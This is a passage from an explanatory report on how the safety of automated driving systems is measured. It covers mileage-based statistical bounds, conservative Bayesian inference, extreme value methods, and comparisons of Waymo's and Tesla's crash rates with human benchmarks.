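If the car fails once during the test, the required distance rises from 3 / λ to 4.7 / λ miles, and after two failures it rises to 6.3 / λ. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows none. If the developer can respond to one failure by extending the test to 4.7 / λ miles, that chance rises to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

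### The RAND study

The best-known application is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2016. In 2013, US traffic killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its developer needs

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

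A clean record of 275 million miles is also a test that good cars often fail. A car twice as safe as human drivers would get through it without a death only 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe 74% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed if some failures occur:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Deaths (1.09) |
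|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 1.6 million miles | 3.9 million | 275 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 51 million | 125 million | 8.8 billion |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 65 million | 161 million | 11 billion |

The second row is based on the number of events needed to estimate a rate. An estimate within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events, and at the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. In the third row, the miles needed rise steeply as the improvement to be shown gets smaller. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

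Reported crashes are 174 times as common as deaths, so a developer can test a claim about crashes with 1/174 as many miles. Waymo's fleet had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026. According to this table, that is enough to test for a 20% improvement in crashes or injuries, but not enough for even the weakest claim about deaths. A developer can't simply infer the death rate from the crash rate, because a car might have few minor collisions and still make an occasional mistake at high speed.

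The study's time estimates are now more outdated for some claims than for others. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving as much as the study assumed, would cover 275 million miles in five months but would still need 17 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock mainly argued that developers can't collect this evidence before release. Larger fleets don't change that if their cars are already carrying passengers.

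### Four assumptions

The formula requires the miles to be independent, but all the cars in a fleet run the same network, so a fault triggered by an ice storm could affect many of them on the same day. If a city has one ice storm in a winter, a thousand cars may drive many icy miles, but those miles test the network in only one storm. Deaths are not independent either, since one crash can kill several people, though this is a smaller problem.

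The second assumption is that conditions stay constant, and the third is that the test routes represent later service. Suppose a car has 1 serious crash per 100 million miles in dry daylight and 20 on wet nights. If 2% of its test miles are on wet nights, its average rate in the test is about 1.4. If 10% of its service miles are on wet nights, its average rate in service is 2.9, although the car hasn't changed. A developer who knows that wet nights raise the crash rate can correct for them. With an end-to-end policy, the condition that raises the rate may be something nobody recorded, such as the angle of the sun on a particular kind of road marking. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires the test to cover the relevant known and unknown situations sufficiently, so the coverage problem returns when the developer plans the test routes.

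Miles driven with a safety driver need further interpretation because, if the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the log shows no crash even though the software may have been about to cause one. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider the trend in the number of takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

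The fourth assumption, that the system stays the same, is the hardest to satisfy. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, so strictly speaking, each new version's mileage starts again at zero. The RAND study's fleet of 100 cars would drive 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer released a new network every month, those miles could show at best that each version's failure rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles. That limit is slightly below the human rate for reported crashes and far above the human rate for deaths. The developer would need about 15,000 cars driving around the clock to reach 275 million miles within the month.

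To count miles driven with an old network as evidence for a new one, the developer needs to argue that the change did no harm. Developers commonly replay old recordings through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace a new road test if nothing but the software has changed and engineers have validated the replay. Replay suits automatic emergency braking, which rarely acts, so the recording usually stays valid. An end-to-end policy steers all the time, so its car soon leaves the recorded path and the recording is no longer valid.

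Another argument relies on a part of the system that didn't change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety monitor could keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part changes. They add that a new network also changes which errors the monitor has to catch.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car drives on public roads, its developer usually has some reason to think it is safe. Bayesian statistics can account for that reason with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. But when a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who picks a convenient one may get an estimate more optimistic than the evidence supports.

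Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Zhao, Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and others have developed, needs only a few statements from the assessor. In the simple case they are:

- a target failure rate, ε, that the engineers tried to achieve
- the probability, θ, that the car already meets the target
- a lowest possible failure rate, since even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst

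Many priors fit these statements, and CBI uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below p, and the test had no failures. In the worst case there are only two possibilities. With probability θ the car only just meets the target and fails at rate ε, and otherwise it only just misses the claim and fails at rate p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

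C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND case. The claim is the human death rate, the target is a rate 100 times lower, and C is 95%. The formula gives these requirements:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
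| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

CBI cuts the RAND figure by three quarters if the developer is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The developer needs this confidence just to show that the car is at least as safe as they are. Zhao and colleagues imagine that it could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The developer of a single end-to-end network has much less basis for such confidence.

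A single death greatly increases the miles required. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. In the worst case for CBI, the car is either nearly perfect or slightly too dangerous. A death is then strong evidence that the car is too dangerous, because a nearly perfect car would be extremely unlikely to have one.

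Zhao and colleagues also use CBI for the update problem. The assessor states the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, which has already driven 69 million miles without a death. To make the same claim for the new version, the developer needs these further miles:

| Confidence that the update did no harm (φ) | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
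| 80% | 170 million |

So a doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles. The figure for 80% is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the old version's calculation started from a 90% belief that it met the target, while the new one's starts only from the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old. Regression tests on a fixed set of scenarios can support φ, but 99% is a lot to claim for a network that may have changed everywhere.

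*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much winter evidence can be reused for the same car in summer. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

CBI also depends on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log counts failures without their type, such as whether a safety monitor braked needlessly or missed a hazard, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic results.

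Developers can limit the risk from a mistaken safety claim by starting with a small deployment. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about one death in its first 10 million miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this practice "confidence bootstrapping." It cites an argument that the practice is inevitable and a CBI method for limiting the risk at each stage. Passengers and other road users still bear that risk while the evidence accumulates.

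### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but a count of them doesn't show how likely a crash is, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers a way to extrapolate. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version, which works roughly like this:

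1. Record the smallest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters below a threshold u, say 1.5 seconds.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a dataset, to the amounts by which they fall below the threshold.
4. Extend the curve to zero seconds, which means a crash.

The probability that a near miss becomes a crash is then

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

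where σ sets the width of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Suppose a car has one near miss per 1,000 miles and σ is 0.15 seconds:

| Shape (ξ) | Estimated crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 98 |

With 400 near misses, the estimate of ξ is uncertain by about ±0.1, so the data could fit any row of this table. The method needs far fewer miles than waiting for crashes, but a small error in the fitted curve can change the estimated crash rate enormously.

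Extreme value theory has had some success on real roads. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used data from a 250,000-kilometre field test and got reasonable estimates compared with rear-end crash statistics. Under the rule of three, a crash-free record of that length would support only an upper bound of one crash per 83,000 kilometres. However, Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of closeness measure significantly affected the result. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses a braking-based measure on field data from Volvo cars and a more systematic way to pick the threshold.

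The extrapolation assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a driver who sometimes brakes a bit late, but less so for a network that occasionally fails to recognise a pedestrian at all, because a car using that network may have no unusual near misses before it hits someone. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes a long debate over such substitutes for crashes, whose validity depends on whether they lead to the same conclusions as crash data. A new driving system lacks the crash data needed for that check.

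### Other ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests, in a project funded by the parts supplier Continental. Besides Bayesian statistics and extreme value theory, they cover these:

| Method | How it saves miles | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Count dangerous behaviour instead of harm | The behaviour is more common | The share of cases that lead to harm is known |
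| Separate the trigger from the response | Each part can use the most suitable data | Data from older systems still apply |
| Use redundant channels | Each channel can meet a weaker target | The channels don't fail together |
| Accept a lower confidence level | The formula gives a smaller number | The extra uncertainty is justifiable |
| Test sequentially | The tester can stop as soon as the results are clear | Both hypotheses are at least as strict as the acceptable rate |
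| Drive more difficult routes | Failures occur more often | The results can be converted back to normal traffic |
| Replay old recordings | Fewer new drives are necessary | The recordings are valid for the new sensors and software |
| Run scenario tests | Tests focus on relevant situations | The scenarios cover real traffic, and results vary smoothly between tested values |

For example, suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in a tenth of these cases, its driver can't avoid a collision in a fifth of those, and half of the collisions injure someone. One needless braking in 100 then causes an injury, so the developer can allow 100 times as many needless brakings as injuries, and can test that limit with a hundredth of the miles needed to test the injury rate directly. But a policy that drives continuously affects how closely other cars follow it, so figures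 from another system may not apply.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing.

### The heavy tail

Developers usually drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may hardly improve safety. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles:

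| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen in 1 billion test miles | practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test. The first car's developer sees each type about ten times and can fix them all. The second car's developer fixes about 1,000 different problems, but 99% of the risk remains. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of event types that are individually negligible but together make up most of the danger.

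In a more recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding one up, but the car should drive on after stopping in the first case and keep waiting in the second. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably fixes even the cases developers have seen, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes them harder to fix.

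The example's numbers are hypothetical, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The objection is also about improving a car rather than measuring it. A Poisson bound covers every kind of failure, including unidentified ones, so a second test of the same length would show that the second car had barely improved.

Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which of the two situations they are in, though this doesn't reduce the risk. For the second car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a type seen only once, so the estimated share of risk from unseen types would be 99%. For the first car, it would be close to zero. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate works for distributions with heavy, roughly power-law tails but can fail for those with lighter tails.

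Supporters of end-to-end learning also reply that a network doesn't learn one case at a time. If the 100,000 types formed 2,000 families of 50, and each fix worked for a whole family, a billion miles would reveal 39% of the families. Fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.65 million. That improvement depends on retraining generalising in the way that Koopman doubts.

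Koopman accepts that a car doesn't need to handle every rare case, only enough of them for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants for situations the car can't resolve. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

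## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

People usually judge a driving system's crash rate by comparing it with that of human drivers. No agency publishes the rate that human drivers would have had on a robotaxi's routes, so researchers have to estimate it from police reports and traffic counts. One poor choice in the estimate can make a robotaxi look several times safer than it is.

### An apparent gain from nothing

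Imagine a system that drives exactly as well as people do. Both have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets. People do 30% of their driving on freeways, while the system does 90%. Its average rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

and the human average is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

| Comparison | System | Humans | Apparent reduction |
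|---|---|---|---|
| Same roads, same kinds of crash | 1.3 | 1.3 | none |
| All human driving as the benchmark | 1.3 | 3.1 | 58% |
| The same, but counting only the system's airbag crashes (a third of its total) | 0.43 | 3.1 | 86% |

In the last row the system seems seven times as safe as human drivers, although it hasn't prevented a single crash.

A bad benchmark can also make automated cars look less safe than they are. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* calculated that test cars drove 42,017 miles per crash between 2014 and 2017, against about 500,000 for conventional cars. But California required test companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, while human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or more than about $1,000 in damage. In 60% of the test cars' crashes, the relative speed was below 10 mph.

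### What has to match

Researchers first have to compare human and automated driving in the same places. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Researchers also have to account for time of day. People drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., when the crash rate is two to six times the average. Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight.

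Human and robotaxi crash rates must also use the same unit. When two cars collide, the police record one crash and two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. According to Waymo, US drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet crashed as often as the average driver, comparing its rate with the first figure would make it appear to crash almost 1.8 times as often.

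NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Researchers can raise the human crash rate to allow for this, or compare only severe crashes, which rarely go unreported. Severe crashes are scarce, so the second option makes the comparison less statistically precise.

Vehicle type and age are harder to match because official mileage data seldom separate new cars with automatic emergency braking from older ones without it.

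### Waymo's record

Waymo's own researchers have published two main comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.14 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than the human benchmarks. The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types.

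Waymo applies the same methods on a public web page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The crashes come from the reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the list. The human rate comes from state crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. In calculating that rate, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32% that go unreported by multiplying the human rate by about 1.47. Crashes count regardless of who caused them or who was hurt.

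| Outcome or crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury: vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to over 99% |
| Injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
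| Injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
| Injury: front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

The ranges are calculated from the crash counts and assume the human rate is exact, so they cover chance variation but not any error in the benchmark. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, including those in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

The correction for unreported crashes strongly affects the injury figures. Without it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. The figure of 841 is better read as a central estimate than as the minimum number of people who avoided injury, which is how Waymo presents it in its September 2026 announcement. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, since Waymo leaves it out for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which are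 down by 95% and 82%.

A separate comparison uses insurance claims, so it doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) criticizes Waymo for not accounting for the age of human-driven cars. That criticism is fair for the police-report comparisons, but the insurance study suggests that accounting for car age would make little difference.

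Waymo has also compared its crash rate with that of human drivers by time of day, using 127 million miles of its own driving. Its rate of injury crashes was lower in every time window, and 53% of the crashes it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Drunk and tired drivers push up the human rate in those hours. Replacing them with robotaxis is a real benefit, but a human average that includes them is easier to beat than the rate of sober, attentive drivers. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulation, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

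### An outside check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took all the federal crash reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes under manual control. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

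The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% range 60 to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged comparable with police records. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles. If the researchers had included all of them, Waymo's crash rate would have appeared 83% higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they were wrong about at least 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. That is unlikely, especially since they counted every uncertain case against Waymo.

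The breakdown by type fills a gap in Waymo's table:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate as a share of the human rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 9% | 2 to 37% |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo | 13 | 60% | 35 to 103% |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 39% | 26 to 59% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 24% | 3 to 169% |
| Cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38 to 369% |

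Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. The evidence that other drivers hit them from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars is weaker, because the uncertainty range just includes no difference. There were too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to draw a conclusion, and only Waymo's longer record is enough for a clear one.

The two benchmarks can also serve as a check on each other. These are the human rates of injury crashes per million miles:

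| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's method is better in principle, but it requires accurate traffic counts for small areas of a city. With the corrected IIHS figure, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. The finding that Waymo's crash rate is below the human benchmark is therefore secure, but the size of the difference in San Francisco is much less certain.

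The analysis was independent, but the mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that an airbag fires whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles in the period they studied. This is weak evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers, who would have had only 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance a third of the time.

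At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's current 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in the "serious injury or worse" category, which has three crashes in total, excluding cases for which Waymo hasn't obtained a police report. Even if all three had been fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time. The reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the data don't yet establish one.

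### From Waymo to a single network

A crash rate reflects the whole operation. In Waymo's case, that includes lidar and radar, detailed maps, remote assistants, a limited service area and the layer that checks each path. The record shows that a vehicle with a learned policy at its core can crash much less often than people do, but not how much of the difference is due to the policy. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often its checking layer rejects a path and what would have happened if the vehicle had followed it.

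For a camera-only car that runs on one network, the record is therefore evidence of little more than what is possible. It doesn't even apply to other companies with similar equipment. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco in some of the same years. In 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the programme later closed. Cruise's mileage isn't public in a usable form, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate its crash rate, and they limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied.

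### Tesla's figures

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known Level 2 system that comes close to the single-network design. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, called a car using FSD "10x safer". In November Tesla removed its older Autopilot system, which is mainly for highways, from the calculation. Tesla now claims that FSD goes seven times as far between crashes as the average driver, which means about 85% fewer crashes per mile.

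Reuters published an examination of these figures on 28 May 2026, which Carrier Management (2026) carried in full. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method, and ten of them described the result as misleading marketing. They object to these comparisons:

| | Tesla's side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Crash severity | An airbag deployed | A tow truck removed a vehicle |
| Average vehicle age | 4.1 years | 12.8 years |
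| Roads | Mostly highways | All US roads |
| Time before the crash in which FSD was on | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 30 seconds under federal reporting rules |

The first mismatch is the most serious, and the only one with a published estimate of its effect. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes for both groups, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Tesla could have done the same, because the federal data it used already included airbag crashes. If the error is equally large in the newer claim, the sevenfold advantage would shrink to a little over twofold.

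Benedetti stresses that even the threefold figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because the other mismatches remain. Vehicle age may matter less than the critics suggest. In Swiss Re's data, recent cars had perhaps 15 to 20% fewer liability claims than cars in general, though these claims don't cover injuries to a car's own occupants. The choice of roads could matter much more, as in the invented example. Drivers also tend to switch assistance off when traffic gets complicated, so the hardest miles are left out of FSD's record.

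Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the findings in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They repeated the objections about severity, vehicle age and the five-second window, and added that the crash count may miss some of the worst cases. Tesla learns of crashes through the car's own data connection, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims, and urged it to make companies disclose their mileage.

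Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, though it acknowledges on its safety page that poor reception or damage can prevent a car from recording an event. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In June, EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) relayed a second Reuters report that Tesla had given the same statistics to Dutch and Swedish authorities. Alvarez (2026), in *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*, replied on EVwire that the Dutch regulator had relied on more than 18 months of its own testing, which defends the approval but does not correct the faults in the statistics.

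Tesla could settle much of this by publishing crashes and miles by road type for the same models with FSD on and off. Drivers would still choose when to use FSD, but the cars would be equally new and the crash definition would be the same.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. Nearly a year later it had about 50 cars there, according to city officials, and some still carried a monitor. Tesla added Dallas and Houston in April 2026.

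The company has to report crashes of these cars to NHTSA, but it doesn't have to report how far they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The senators also accuse Tesla of routinely redacting the details of its crash reports as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't calculate Tesla's crash rate or tell a scraped bumper from a serious mistake. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports work as surveillance but can't support a comparison without data on exposure.

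*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. It covers all companies that file reports. An unusually large share of pedestrian crashes in a fleet would deserve attention, but it can also mean that other crashes have become rare. The data end in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

Even with full disclosure, it would take a long time to tell whether a small fleet is safer than human drivers. If 50 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.8 million miles in a year. Human drivers in Austin would have about 0.3 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a year without one would be likely even if the cars were no safer.

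### What supervised miles measure

A supervised car's crash record is the joint result of the policy and the person watching it. Suppose the policy makes m dangerous mistakes per million miles, each of which would end in a crash, and the driver catches a share r of them. The crash rate from these mistakes is then

m × (1 − r)

| | Dangerous mistakes per million miles | Share the driver catches | Crashes with a supervisor | Crashes without one |
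|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, alert driver | 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| New version, complacent driver | 25 | 95% | 1.25 | 25 |

In this invented case, the new policy is four times better, yet the supervised crash rate has gone up. Anyone who used the supervised rate of 1.25 to estimate the driverless rate would underestimate it by a factor of 20.

People do become complacent, and IIHS warns that the monotony of supervision tires drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much. But former Tesla employees told Reuters of clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. Tesla's crash count would not include such a failure. Reuters didn't see the clips, and nobody outside Tesla knows how common such takeovers are.

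Waymo's early tests show that test drivers can selectively prevent the crashes that would count against the software. According to *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, Waymo's supervised cars had 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all of them the other driver's fault. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if its test drivers hadn't intervened, and found 7 more crashes, all caused by its own car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts both real and simulated collisions for 6.1 million supervised miles. Including the simulated collisions is much more honest than leaving them out, but it makes the result depend on the simulation.

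Supervised data is still useful for judging a Level 2 car. Buyers will supervise the car when they use it, so the joint crash rate of driver and system is the right measure. That rate becomes misleading when a company uses it to argue that the car is ready to drive without supervision.

### What disengagement counts can add

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, initiated by either the human or the system. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a developer can see a change within weeks, and the recordings show where the policy performs poorly. Screens in Tesla's data-labelling office in Utah displayed the miles between driver interventions. A former employee told Reuters that the figure went up and down "like the stock market", with no steady improvement.

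If the miles between interventions don't rise, the software may not be improving, but changes in drivers, routes or weather could also explain the result. The intervention count alone isn't enough to tell which. It depends partly on how much drivers trust the system, because a nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong and a trusting one lets a real mistake go. If owners grow more relaxed, the miles between interventions rise even though the driving policy is the same. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

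Disengagement counts can also miss crashes in which another driver misjudges what the automated car will do. If the car brakes oddly and someone runs into the back of it, the supervisor may never have seen a reason to take over. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of California's reports, found the automated car at fault in only one of twelve crashes. In most of the remaining eleven, the other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently.

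To use interventions as safety evidence, a developer has to simulate what would have happened without each one, as Waymo did, and estimate how severe any resulting crash would have been.

### Claims the crash data support

The best of these data support the claim that Waymo's fleet, over its past software releases and in the places where it has operated, has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the drivers around it. This holds for the common crash types and, with wider margins of error, for serious injuries. No public data support a comparable claim about Tesla's system.

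Waymo's claim is about an average across all its releases, which it pools because splitting the miles would leave too few for each one. A fault in the newest release would therefore hardly change the average. If that release had injured five more pedestrians, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82.1% to 81.6%. The reduction for pedestrians would have fallen from 93% to 87%, still within its margin of error.

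None of the places in Waymo's data gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in the places Waymo expands to next. Waymo uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to decide whether a release is safe enough to deploy. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked.

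## Inspecting the network and guarding its output

Crash records describe past software and don't explain why it acted as it did. Engineers who want to know whether a new network will brake for the pedestrian behind the van, and why, would like to regain the modular design's readable information about what the software has detected and a part small enough to verify. They can recover some of that information by inspecting the network, and some of the ability to verify by adding a separate component that checks the network's output.

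### Objects on the screen

An auxiliary output is anything a driving network predicts besides the driving command, such as detected objects, lane lines or the likely paths of other cars. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a model that produces driving actions alongside written rationales and predictions about other road users. Usually, each output has its own final layers, called a head, and all the heads use the same internal signals.

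If the object head marks a pedestrian, that information has reached the signals it shares with the driving head, but the driving head may give it almost no weight. So a correct box around the pedestrian is weak evidence that the car will brake, although a missing box is a good reason to investigate. For example, if the object head failed to mark the pedestrian in most of the clips where the car braked late, the developer would know what training data to collect.

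To find out whether the pedestrian caused the braking, engineers have to change something, for instance by erasing the pedestrian from the video, and check whether the car still brakes. Researchers have recently applied this kind of test to models that output explanations of their decisions in words.

### Whether the written reasons drive the car

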